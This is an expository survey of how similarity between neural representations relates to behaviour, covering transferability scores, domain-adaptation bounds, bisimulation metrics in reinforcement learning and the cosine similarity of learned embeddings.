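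Surprisingly, training on the reversed pair recovered about 70 per cent of the improvement on Yes/No that training on Yes/No itself would have given. Before training, the model gave "Yes" a probability of about 5 per cent when the answer was true. Training with the labels reversed raised this to about 30 per cent, because the model learned that the answer would be one of the two words. FisherSketch does not account for the direction of an update, but this did no harm here, and it predicted the benefit correctly.

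On more natural text, activations were informative. Sweeney collected 100 domains from eight datasets and gave each score 24 candidate sources per target.

| Score | Best source chosen |
|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 46.3% |
| FisherSketch | 45.7% |
| Similarity of errors alone | 41.3% |
| Similarity of the model's initial loss on the two domains | 28% |
| Chance | 4.2% |

The top two results differed by much less than either varied between seeds. With both scores, the chosen sources provided about 98 per cent of the benefit of the best source, so most wrong choices made little difference. Domains of ordinary text presumably differ both in the words the model reads and in the words it has to predict, which would make activations and errors vary together. The activation score in these tests compared the average products of pairs of neurons' activations in the two domains. It was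 not CKA, which needs the same inputs on both sides.

CKA did well in a test where last-layer alignment was undefined because the tasks had different outputs. Across eight versions of a vision transformer, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.67 with transfer to a linear probe and 0.66 with transfer after LoRA. The best update-based score for the inner layers reached 0.32. Eight models are few, but the result favours CKA over the kind of score that Sweeney proposes.

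### Matching the representations of two domains

Engineers also try to create similarity to improve transfer. In unsupervised domain adaptation, they have labelled data from a source domain, such as daytime photographs, but only unlabelled data from the target domain, such as night-time ones. Many methods train a single network to produce the same distribution of activations for both domains, in the hope that a classifier trained on the source will then work on the target. Domain-adversarial training, for example, adds a second network that predicts the domain from the first network's representation, and trains the first network to make those predictions wrong.

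The usual justification is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it as follows. In words, a classifier's error on the target is at most its error on the source, plus a distance between the domains, plus the lowest total error that any single classifier could achieve on both. In symbols, for a classifier h from a permitted set H,

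ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(D_S, D_T) + λ*

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on the source and target, and D_S and D_T are the distributions of their inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of inputs, and the distance d is twice the largest difference in that share between the two domains, over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ*, is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any classifier in H can reach. A further term, omitted here, shrinks as the number of examples grows.

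Domain adaptation methods reduce the source error and the distance between the domains because they can do both without target labels. Measuring λ* requires those labels, so the methods have to assume it is small. Zhao and colleagues show with a simple example that matching the domains can itself make λ* large.

In the example, each input is a single number x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 if x is above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 if x is below 1.5. A single classifier that outputs 1 whenever x is between −0.5 and 1.5 labels all source and target inputs correctly. The network maps each input to a representation z by adding 1 to source inputs and subtracting 1 from target inputs.

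| Domain | Input x | Representation z | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Source | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both domains now fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so every distance between their distributions is 0. But at every point of the interval the two domains have opposite labels. Whatever a classifier answers for a given z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

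ε_S + ε_T = 1

A classifier with no errors on the source is therefore wrong on every target input. The Ben-David bound still holds, but only because λ* has risen from 0 to 1, so it now guarantees only that the target error is at most 1.

If the network sends each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1, the target inputs still fill the interval evenly, but both domains now have the label 1 above 0.5, so a single classifier can be perfect on both. With either map, the distributions match and the source error can be 0, so distinguishing the good map from the bad one requires target labels.

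### When matching helps and when it must hurt

Zhao and colleagues replace λ* with a term that shows what is missing. Let f_S and f_T be the correct labelling rules in the two domains. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d̃(D_S, D_T) + min( E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| )

where d̃ is a similar distance between the input distributions, and E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. The bound also applies to representations, if f_S and f_T are the labelling rules in terms of z. In the example, the last term is then 1. If instead the same rule is correct for both domains, the term is 0, and matching distributions together with a low source error do guarantee a low target error. Domain matching is therefore sound when the representation keeps the two labelling rules close together.

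Even a map that gives source and target representations the same distribution cannot avoid errors if the labels are not equally common in the two domains. Suppose that half of the source inputs but 90 per cent of the target inputs have the label 1. Any classifier that uses these representations outputs 1 for the same share q of inputs in both domains. Its error is then at least |q − 0.5| on the source and |q − 0.9| on the target, which add up to at least 0.4. A classifier that is perfect on the source must therefore be wrong on at least 40 per cent of the target.

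Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers imperfect matching:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations) )²

The distance d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the domains, and the bound applies only when the distance between the labels is at least as large as the distance between the representations. The guaranteed error grows as the representations become more alike, but it can be much lower than the actual error. For the 50 and 90 per cent above, with a perfect match, the bound is only 0.07. In the interval example it is 0, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because half of the inputs in each domain have the label 1. Equal label frequencies therefore do not guarantee success.

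Zhao and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training to three datasets of handwritten and photographed digits, in which some digits are more common than others. In all four combinations of source and target that they plotted, accuracy on the target rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. This pattern fits the theory, and it appeared again with deliberately unbalanced datasets. Matching the source and target representations helped at first, so the practical risk came from continuing to optimise the match.

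*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine matched representations with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. The alternative in its title is to match conditional distributions, class by class. The network should represent cats in the target similarly to cats in the source, but cats may be more common in one domain than in the other. This condition rules out the bad map in the interval example, where the inputs labelled 1 lie above 0.5 in the source and below it in the target. It is harder to enforce because a method has to estimate the unknown target labels.

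### Tests of transferability scores

Sweeney's theorem and the interval example both show that representations without labels are not enough. *Transferability scores* also use the labels. An engineer runs a pretrained model on the target dataset without fine-tuning it, and the score measures how well the resulting features fit the labels. LogME, for instance, estimates how well a linear model could explain the labels from the features. GBC treats each class as a cloud of points and measures how much the clouds overlap. PARC is a form of RSA that correlates distances between features with distances between labels.

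Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, tested 23 such scores and distances in more than 42,000 experiments with image classifiers. They compared each score with two outcomes. One was the accuracy after fine-tuning. The other was the gain from pretraining, relative to the same network trained from random weights:

gain = (accuracy with pretraining − accuracy from random weights) / accuracy with pretraining

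The table shows a weighted Kendall's τ, which gives more weight to pairs that include a top performer. The figures for changes of architecture are averages of Sorkhei and colleagues' results for 12 datasets.

| Score | Accuracy: domain and task change | Accuracy: only the domain changes | Accuracy: only the number of classes changes | Accuracy: only the architecture changes | Gain: domain and task change |
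|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | −0.47 | 0.63 | −0.24 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| GBC | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| PARC | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Closeness of domains, average of five distances | −0.30 | 0.07 | −0.93 | – | 0.70 |
| Fewer classes | 0.55 | – | 0.98 | – | −0.63 |
| k-NN | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

No existing score did well in every setting. LogME was among the best when only the domain changed, for example from photographs to sketches of the same 345 kinds of object, but it ranked datasets in roughly the wrong order when the task also changed. GBC showed nearly the opposite pattern.

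Distances between domains failed to predict accuracy but predicted the gain from pretraining well. Accuracy depends heavily on how hard the target task is, which the distance between two sets of images does not measure. A medical dataset with five classes may be far from ordinary photographs and still be easier than a dataset with 555 classes of bird. The gain partly controls for task difficulty because it compares two networks on the same task. A researcher can therefore learn something from the distance about whether pretraining on a given source will help, but not about how accurate the final model will be.

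The row for the number of classes is a useful control because preferring tasks with fewer classes requires no network. This rule predicts accuracy almost as well as k-NN when both domain and task change, and equally well when only the number of classes changes. High correlations in those two columns are therefore weak evidence that a score measures anything about the representation.

Sorkhei and colleagues propose the k-NN score. They set aside a fifth of the target's training images and use the pretrained features to classify each one by its nearest neighbours among the rest. The score is the accuracy of these classifications. It was the only one of the 24 scores whose correlation was positive in every experiment. This is probably because it is a trial run of the target task itself, though one that takes little compute, so the score is less likely to diverge from the behaviour.

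Other tests suggest that published results for these scores are too favourable. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examines a standard benchmark in which scores rank 11 pretrained image models for each target dataset. It compares six scores with a fixed ranking that ignores the dataset and mostly places larger models first. The fixed ranking achieved an average weighted τ of 0.91, while LogME, the best of the six scores, achieved 0.57. One model, ResNet-152, came first on eight of the benchmark's ten datasets, so there was little variation between datasets for a score to predict.

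When Singh and colleagues removed the four largest models from the two families with several sizes, most scores' correlations with accuracy dropped sharply. On all but two datasets, every correlation fell below 0.6. These correlations are noisy because only seven models were left, but engineers usually have to choose among models of similar size, so the result is still relevant. The gap between two models' scores also didn't reliably indicate how much their accuracy differed. On a dataset of pet photographs, the same difference in LogME could correspond to a difference in accuracy of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

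Pretraining data also matter. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, found that the average correlation for one score, ETran, was 0.56 for models pretrained on ImageNet but 0.14 for models pretrained on CIFAR-100. They propose a score based on how much a model's weights change during brief training. It needs no target labels, because the model labels the target images itself and then trains on those labels for two epochs. The less its weights change, the better its score. They report that this score beat the others for models pretrained on CIFAR-100 and on another small dataset, while ETran remained the best for ImageNet models.

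### Predicting performance on new classes

Some predictions use only data from the original training task. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in a network's features that it would do badly on unseen classes. They measured properties of a single representation instead of the similarity between two.

For each class, they considered the cloud of activation vectors in the layer before the readout. Its *effective dimension* D is close in spirit to the participation ratio but gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. Its *utility* Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the class more than separating it requires. Together with the cloud's relative radius R, these determine how many neurons are needed to tell P classes apart after a random projection:

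N = P · D / ( Ψ · (1 + 1/R²) )

A lower dimension makes the known classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it is also associated with worse performance on new classes. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with many settings. All the networks exceeded 99 per cent training accuracy and reached 88 to 95 per cent test accuracy, but their results differed greatly on linear probes for the classes of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Higher dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 predicted better probe results across architectures, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted them weakly and inconsistently. They suggest that a network with overly compressed classes has specialised in a few features and lost variation that new classes would need. The link between higher dimension and better performance on new classes holds only among well-trained networks, since untrained ones have a very high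 dimension and generalise poorly.

They then applied the rule to 20 publicly available ImageNet architectures, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that had higher ImageNet accuracy. When dimension and utility selected the same set, that set performed better on other datasets in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only about a third of the same comparisons.

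That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of 126 comparisons. For the two largest transformers, the rule was right in only 5 of 18. The tests on CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence because they varied the training settings systematically.

The rule also did not hold for corrupted versions of familiar images, such as noisy or pixellated ones. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor for these images, although it did not always work. New classes may require features that the original task did not, while corrupted images keep the same classes and readout. A property of the representation that predicts one kind of generalisation may therefore be a poor predictor of the other.

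## State distances in reinforcement learning

Researchers who use measures such as CKA compare representations first, then check whether the score predicts behaviour. Some reinforcement learning researchers instead use behaviour to define a distance between states, then train a network to produce representations that lie that far apart.

A reinforcement-learning problem has states, such as the positions of a robot, and actions. Taking action a in state s gives a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state drawn from a probability distribution P(s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s.

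### The bisimulation metric

Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to groups of states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2004, object that this is too strict, because a tiny change in one probability can make two bisimilar states count as different. They replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives it in the form

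d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W( P(s, a), P(t, a) ) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because W depends on d, d appears on both sides of the equation. To compute it, one starts with a distance of 0 between all states and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution.

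This metric has a proven link to behaviour:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof follows value iteration, the standard procedure for computing V*. It starts with V₀ = 0 everywhere and sets Vₙ₊₁(s) to the largest value, over actions, of the reward plus γ times the average of Vₙ over the next states. Let dₙ be the distance after n rounds. At n = 0, the values and distances are all 0, so the inequality holds. If it holds for Vₙ and dₙ, it also holds one round later:

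1. The difference between Vₙ₊₁(s) and Vₙ₊₁(t) is at most the largest difference for any single action.
2. For each action, that difference is at most the difference in reward plus γ times the difference between the two averages of Vₙ.
3. Moving probability from u to v changes the average of Vₙ by at most the amount moved times dₙ(u, v), so the two averages differ by at most W.

Together these steps give the bound dₙ₊₁(s, t), and in the limit the inequality holds for V* and d. The same reasoning bounds the difference between each action's value in s and its value in t. Therefore, if an agent in t takes the action that is best in s and acts optimally afterwards, it loses at most 2d(s, t) in value.

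A large distance does not show that two states have very different optimal values or need different actions. For example, suppose a corridor has five cells, and entering the middle cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, and γ is 0.9. The best action is to move right in cells 1 and 2 and left in cells 4 and 5. Cells 1 and 2 have optimal values of 0.9 and 1, but the distance between them is 1.90 because moving right earns a reward in cell 2 but not in cell 1. Cells 2 and 4 are slightly closer together, at 1.81, although they need opposite actions.

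Ferns and colleagues used the metric to shrink a problem by merging similar states. If every state in a group lies within ε of one chosen member, the group's optimal value differs from that of any state in it by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9. On a grid of 25 cells, a tighter version of this bound followed the shape of the actual error but became looser as γ increased. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends the metric to continuous states, and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the value bounds to problems without discounting.

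### Training an encoder to match the metric

The time needed to compute the exact metric grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states, which rules it out for camera images. The maximum over actions is a further obstacle when actions are continuous, as with the forces on a robot's joints. In 2020, Castro proposed an *on-policy* version that considers only what the current policy π does:

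d_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ · W( P_π(s), P_π(t) )

Here r_π and P_π are the expected reward and the distribution of next states under π. This distance bounds the difference in value under π, not the difference in optimal value.

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), from *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, trains an encoder φ to reproduce this distance. For pairs of states from stored experience, it minimises

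( ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖₁ − |r_s − r_t| − γ · W₂( P̂(φ(s)), P̂(φ(t)) ) )²

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences, P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next representation, and W₂ is a variant of W that is easy to compute for Gaussian distributions. The policy sees only φ(s). The aim is for irrelevant details, such as a video playing behind a robot, to leave φ(s) unchanged.

*MICo* (2021), by Castro, Kastner and colleagues, replaces the Wasserstein distance with the average distance between a next state drawn for s and one drawn independently for t. This average is easier to estimate from samples, but it can give a state a non-zero distance from itself. If a coin flip decides which of two states comes next, and those states are 1 apart, the self-distance is at least γ/2. *MICo* reports strong results when added to several agents that play Atari video games. *PAMD* (2026) points out that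 the choice of distance between the vectors also matters, because a given vector distance may not be able to reproduce the behavioural one.

The full metric is 0 between two observations that differ only in an irrelevant background. The on-policy metric is guaranteed to be 0 only if the policy ignores the background too. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an optimal policy may depend on the background. If two actions are equally good in the long run but earn different immediate rewards, an optimal policy can choose between them according to the background, which makes the on-policy distance positive.

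### Collapse under sparse reward

Sparse rewards cause the opposite error, a distance of 0 between states that require different actions. Suppose the agent in the corridor always walks to the nearest end wall and stays there. It never receives a reward, so the on-policy distance between every pair of cells outside the middle is 0.

| Cells | Best actions | Difference in optimal value | Full metric | On-policy metric, agent avoids the middle | On-policy metric, optimal policy |
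|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Both right | 0.1 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 2 and 4 | Opposite | 0 | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | Opposite | 0 | 1.63 | 0 | 0 |

An encoder that matched this metric perfectly would map all four cells to the same point. A deterministic policy that depends only on the representation would have to move in the same direction everywhere, so it could reach the middle from one side at most. Random exploration might still find the reward and restore some distances, but that could take a very long time in a long corridor.

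A better policy does not fully solve the problem. Under the optimal policy, cells 2 and 4 both earn a reward of 1 on the next step, so the on-policy distance between them is again 0, although they need opposite actions. This is consistent with the metric's guarantee, because the two cells have equal values. As with domain matching, giving two situations the same representation is safe only if the same answer is right for both.

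Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove that the on-policy distance between any two states is at most the largest difference in expected reward under the policy, divided by 1 − γ. If all rewards are equal, every distance is therefore 0. When transitions are deterministic, the average distance equals the average reward difference divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, the average distance is about 2 for an agent that earns a reward of 1 on 1 per cent of its steps, and 50 for an agent that earns it on half of them. The encoder must therefore keep rescaling its representations as the policy improves.

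They propose two remedies for collapse. The first is an intrinsic reward for reaching states that the transition model predicted badly, which encourages exploration and also makes rewards differ between states. The second is to train the encoder so that another model can work out which action led from one state to the next. In the corridor, the representation would then have to keep neighbouring cells apart even without any reward.

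*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference in rewards with a difference in predicted rewards, and proves that the resulting metric does not degenerate when the predictions contain random error. However, a distance based on prediction error does not necessarily separate cells that require different actions.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) argues that bisimulation representations suit a known, fixed reward but may omit features that the agent needs when the task changes. In the corridor, for example, an encoder trained with the optimal policy would merge cells 2 and 4, but a later task might reward only one of them.

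### Transition models and missing data

Representations can also explode. DBC compares next states using its own model's predictions, which are not constrained to the range of real representations. If the model places next states 2 per cent further apart than current ones and γ is 0.99, the discounted distance is 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, times the current distance. The target then always exceeds the current distance, so training keeps pushing the representations apart.

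DBC also departs from the theory by using W₂ instead of W and by measuring distance differently between representations than inside W₂. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that existing proofs of a unique metric do not cover this combination. The true distance cannot exceed the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, so to prevent explosion they shrink any representation, including a predicted one, that is longer than half that limit.

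They tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, rewarding only 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. DBC's representations grew very large and it struggled with the task. With the limit on length, it did as well as soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains its encoder without a metric. When they added irrelevant noise to the inputs, SAC failed too, but DBC with both the length limit and intrinsic rewards still solved the task.

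In a second task, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. No method succeeded without intrinsic rewards, and even with them DBC failed unless its representations were limited. The limit seems to prevent explosion. The intrinsic rewards may have helped mainly by improving exploration rather than the metric, but these experiments do not separate the two effects.

Even a stable model with small errors weakens the guarantee considerably. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bound the error in value when an agent uses a learned distance to merge states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, their bound multiplies the transition model's error by 19,800, although no value can exceed 100. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the bound offers little assurance about a trained network.

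Offline learning has the further problem of missing data. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, which may not show what follows each state, and the distance between two states depends on what follows them. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Zang, Li and colleagues, replaces the usual average in the recursion with an expectile, a kind of average that weights errors above and below it differently. At one extreme setting, the distance uses only pairs of states whose corresponding actions occur in the dataset. This reduces the risk of fitting distances that the data do not support. It cannot supply missing experience, so recordings of the agent that avoids the middle of the corridor would still contain no rewards.

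### Comparing optimal actions instead of rewards

If the aim is to give states the same representation when they need the same actions, a metric can compare actions directly. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define a *policy similarity metric* by replacing the reward difference with a difference between optimal policies:

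d*(s, t) = D( π*(s), π*(t) ) + γ · W( P_π*(s), P_π*(t) )

When the actions are discrete, D is 0 if the optimal policy takes the same action in both states and 1 if it takes opposite actions. In the corridor, the distance is 1 between cells 2 and 4 and 1.9 between cells 1 and 5. Both distances were 0 under the optimal policy's reward-based metric.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that this distance limits the harm from copying behaviour. Suppose an agent in a new environment always takes the action that is optimal in the most similar state of a familiar environment. Its total discounted disagreement with the optimal policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between its starting state and the closest match. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 199, so the match has to be very close for the bound to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues also show that no such bound is possible for the on-policy bisimulation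 metric.

They tested the metric on a game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle from exactly the right distance. Combining 26 obstacle positions with 11 floor heights gave 286 versions of the game. Agents trained on 18 of these and were tested on the other 268. All the agents in the table trained to imitate optimal play, using images with randomly altered appearance. The three columns differ in how the training versions were spread over the positions and heights.

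| Extra training signal | Unseen versions solved, wide spread | Narrow spread | Random spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| On-policy bisimulation metric | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| Policy similarity metric | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

The bisimulation metric made generalisation worse. It assigns a distance of 0 to states that are the same number of steps from the start, because their future rewards are the same, even when the obstacle is close in one version and far away in another. The metric therefore discards the distance to the obstacle, which the agent needs.

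The choice of metric does not explain the whole gain, because the two metrics in the table also used different training losses. The bisimulation agent adjusted distances directly, as DBC does. The policy similarity agent used a contrastive loss, which pulls each state towards its closest match in another version and pushes it away from the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tried all four combinations on the wide spread:

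| Metric | Matching distances directly | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy bisimulation | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| Policy similarity | 17.5% | 87.0% |

Policy similarity was the better metric, but it gave the worst result when used without the contrastive loss. Agarwal and colleagues found that direct matching had left states far apart in the representation even when their policy similarity distance was 0. A metric can therefore capture the right behaviour and still fail if training does not reproduce its distances in the representation.

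The policy similarity metric also requires optimal policies for the training environments, which an agent normally does not have. Approximate ones may be enough. In the jumping game, the method worked almost as well when the policies used to compute the metric took the wrong action 40 per cent of the time. In six robot-control tasks with unfamiliar videos in the background, Agarwal and colleagues computed the metric from learned policies. Their agents scored 19 to 120 points higher, out of 1,000, than agents that had the same pretraining but no metric.

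### How much of the gain comes from the metric

Methods such as DBC usually combine several components, so a higher score does not show that the metric was responsible. Luo and colleagues compared five metric-based methods with two baselines, SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains the encoder to predict rewards and, through a *self-prediction* loss, the next representation, but it has no metric loss. They tested the methods on 20 robot-control tasks with numerical inputs and 14 with images. Varying the kinds of noise and background produced 370 task configurations, each run with 12 random seeds for numerical inputs or 5 for images.

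SimSR, a relative of MICo, did best on most tasks with numerical inputs, and RAP, another method in this family, did best on most tasks with images. DBC was consistently the worst. Luo and colleagues then examined six tasks with strong noise in the numerical inputs and added layer normalisation, a routine step that rescales each representation. The table shows their average results over the six tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

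| Method | Metric loss? | Self-prediction loss? | Reward without layer normalisation | Reward with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with limited length | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average and brought it level with SimSR, which already had a normalisation step. When Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a simplified SimSR, its performance dropped sharply. In this study DBC is essentially DeepMDP with a metric loss added, so comparing the two comes close to a direct test of the metric. With layer normalisation, DeepMDP scored 790 and DBC scored 312. However, Luo and colleagues took most settings from earlier work on images, so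 better tuning might narrow the gap.

They also tested the metric loss by itself. A SAC agent collected the data, and a separate encoder learned from them without influencing the agent. To evaluate the encoder, they compared Pos, the average distance between representations of the same underlying state with different noise, with Neg, the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations:

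denoising factor = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

The factor is 1 if the encoder ignores the noise completely and 0 if noise separates observations as much as real differences do. Encoders trained only on a metric loss removed some noise, but generally less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement.

RAP's success with images is not clear evidence for the metric either. Luo and colleagues kept a setting from RAP's published code that they say almost disables metric learning. They also found that greyscale background videos, a common test in earlier papers, were not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. Good results on that test therefore do not show that a method needs a metric to ignore distractions.

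All the agents in the study were built on SAC, and the tasks were continuous control, mainly locomotion. The results do not settle whether MICo's gains on Atari games, where actions are discrete, come from its metric.

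## Cosine similarity between learned embeddings

An *embedding* is a vector that a model learns for one item, such as a word, a sentence, a film or a product. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / ( ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ )

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. People take a high cosine as a sign that two sentences mean the same thing, that a document answers a query, or that a customer who wants one product will want another. Some systems act on it automatically. For example, a semantic cache reuses a stored answer when the cosine between a new question and an old one reaches a threshold such as 0.8.

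Bisimulation metrics start from behaviour, but engineers often apply cosine similarity to vectors that a model learned for some other purpose.

### Why some training objectives leave cosines undetermined

Many recommender systems use *matrix factorisation*. They learn a vector for each user and one for each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that the cosine similarities between the learned vectors can be arbitrary even when the system's predictions are well defined.

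Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and two users have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now multiply the first coordinate of every item vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user vector by 10. The two changes cancel in every dot product, much as a readout can cancel a change in a hidden layer. But the cosine between the items becomes

(10 · 10 − 1 · 1) / (√101 · √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

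| Change to item vectors | Item vectors | User vectors | Predictions for user 1; user 2 | Cosine between items | Sum of all squared coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1; 1, −1 | 0 | 6 |
| First coordinate × 10 | (10, 1), (10, −1) | (0.1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1; 1, −1 | 0.98 | 203 |
| Second coordinate × 10 | (1, 10), (1, −10) | (1, 0), (0, 0.1) | 1, 1; 1, −1 | −0.98 | 203 |

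In the general case, a matrix X records which users consumed which items. The model learns two matrices, A and B, each with one row per item. The rows of B are the item embeddings, the rows of XA are the user embeddings, and the predictions are XABᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal,

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

Whether training settles on a particular D depends on the regularisation, a penalty on large values that limits overfitting. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

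- **Product penalty:** ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- **Separate penalties:** ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ( ‖XA‖² + ‖B‖² )

The product penalty depends on A and B only through ABᵀ, so it is the same for every D and leaves the cosines undetermined. The separate penalties add up the squared coordinates of the user and item vectors (last column of the table). This sum rises from 6 to 203 when either coordinate is stretched, so the separate penalties prevent rescaling. Only rotation is still possible, and it does not change the cosines.

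The separate penalties make the cosine unique but not necessarily useful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they select the best scaling. If the first user's vector were (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), the separate penalties would yield item vectors with a cosine of 0.33 instead of 0. An increase is plausible, since that user now gives both items a higher score, but 0.33 may not match anyone's judgement of how similar the items are.

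Under the product penalty, if the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one optimal solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, so each item is similar only to itself. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three choices of D gave very different patterns of item similarity. Steck and colleagues used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items.

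They also cite earlier work in which the product penalty gave more accurate predictions on held-out data than the separate penalties. So the objective that better predicts users' choices can be the one that leaves item similarity undefined. A training run still ends with one particular scaling, whose cosines may be useful, but the objective gives no reason to expect this. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any.

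They suggest training on cosine similarity itself, or computing cosines between rows of XABᵀ, which D cannot change. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, develops the first suggestion and argues that the training objective is at fault. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, stretching a coordinate normally breaks this requirement. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because it leaves their cosines unchanged. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) still have a cosine of 0.98.

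Bouhsine's proof holds only if the items vary enough. Scaled to length 1, the original pair becomes (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Rescaling the coordinates can turn these into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would no longer be 1. A large catalogue usually has enough variety.

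### Word-similarity tests as predictors

Researchers were already using cosines to judge embeddings in the 2010s, when most language systems gave each word a single fixed vector. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues describe the usual test in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016). People rate pairs of words for similarity, for example 9.15 out of 10 for "money" and "cash". The researcher computes the cosine between the two vectors in each pair and reports the rank correlation between cosines and ratings. This is an *intrinsic* test, because it examines the vectors alone. An *extrinsic* test measures how well a system performs a language task with those vectors as its input.

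Intrinsic tests are quick and need little compute, but Faruqui and colleagues cite studies that found no strong correlation between them and performance on tasks such as text classification and parsing. They also question the human similarity ratings used in these tests. In one popular dataset, "cup" and "coffee" are rated more similar than "car" and "train", although a cup and coffee are merely related. They recommend comparing word vectors on the intended task.

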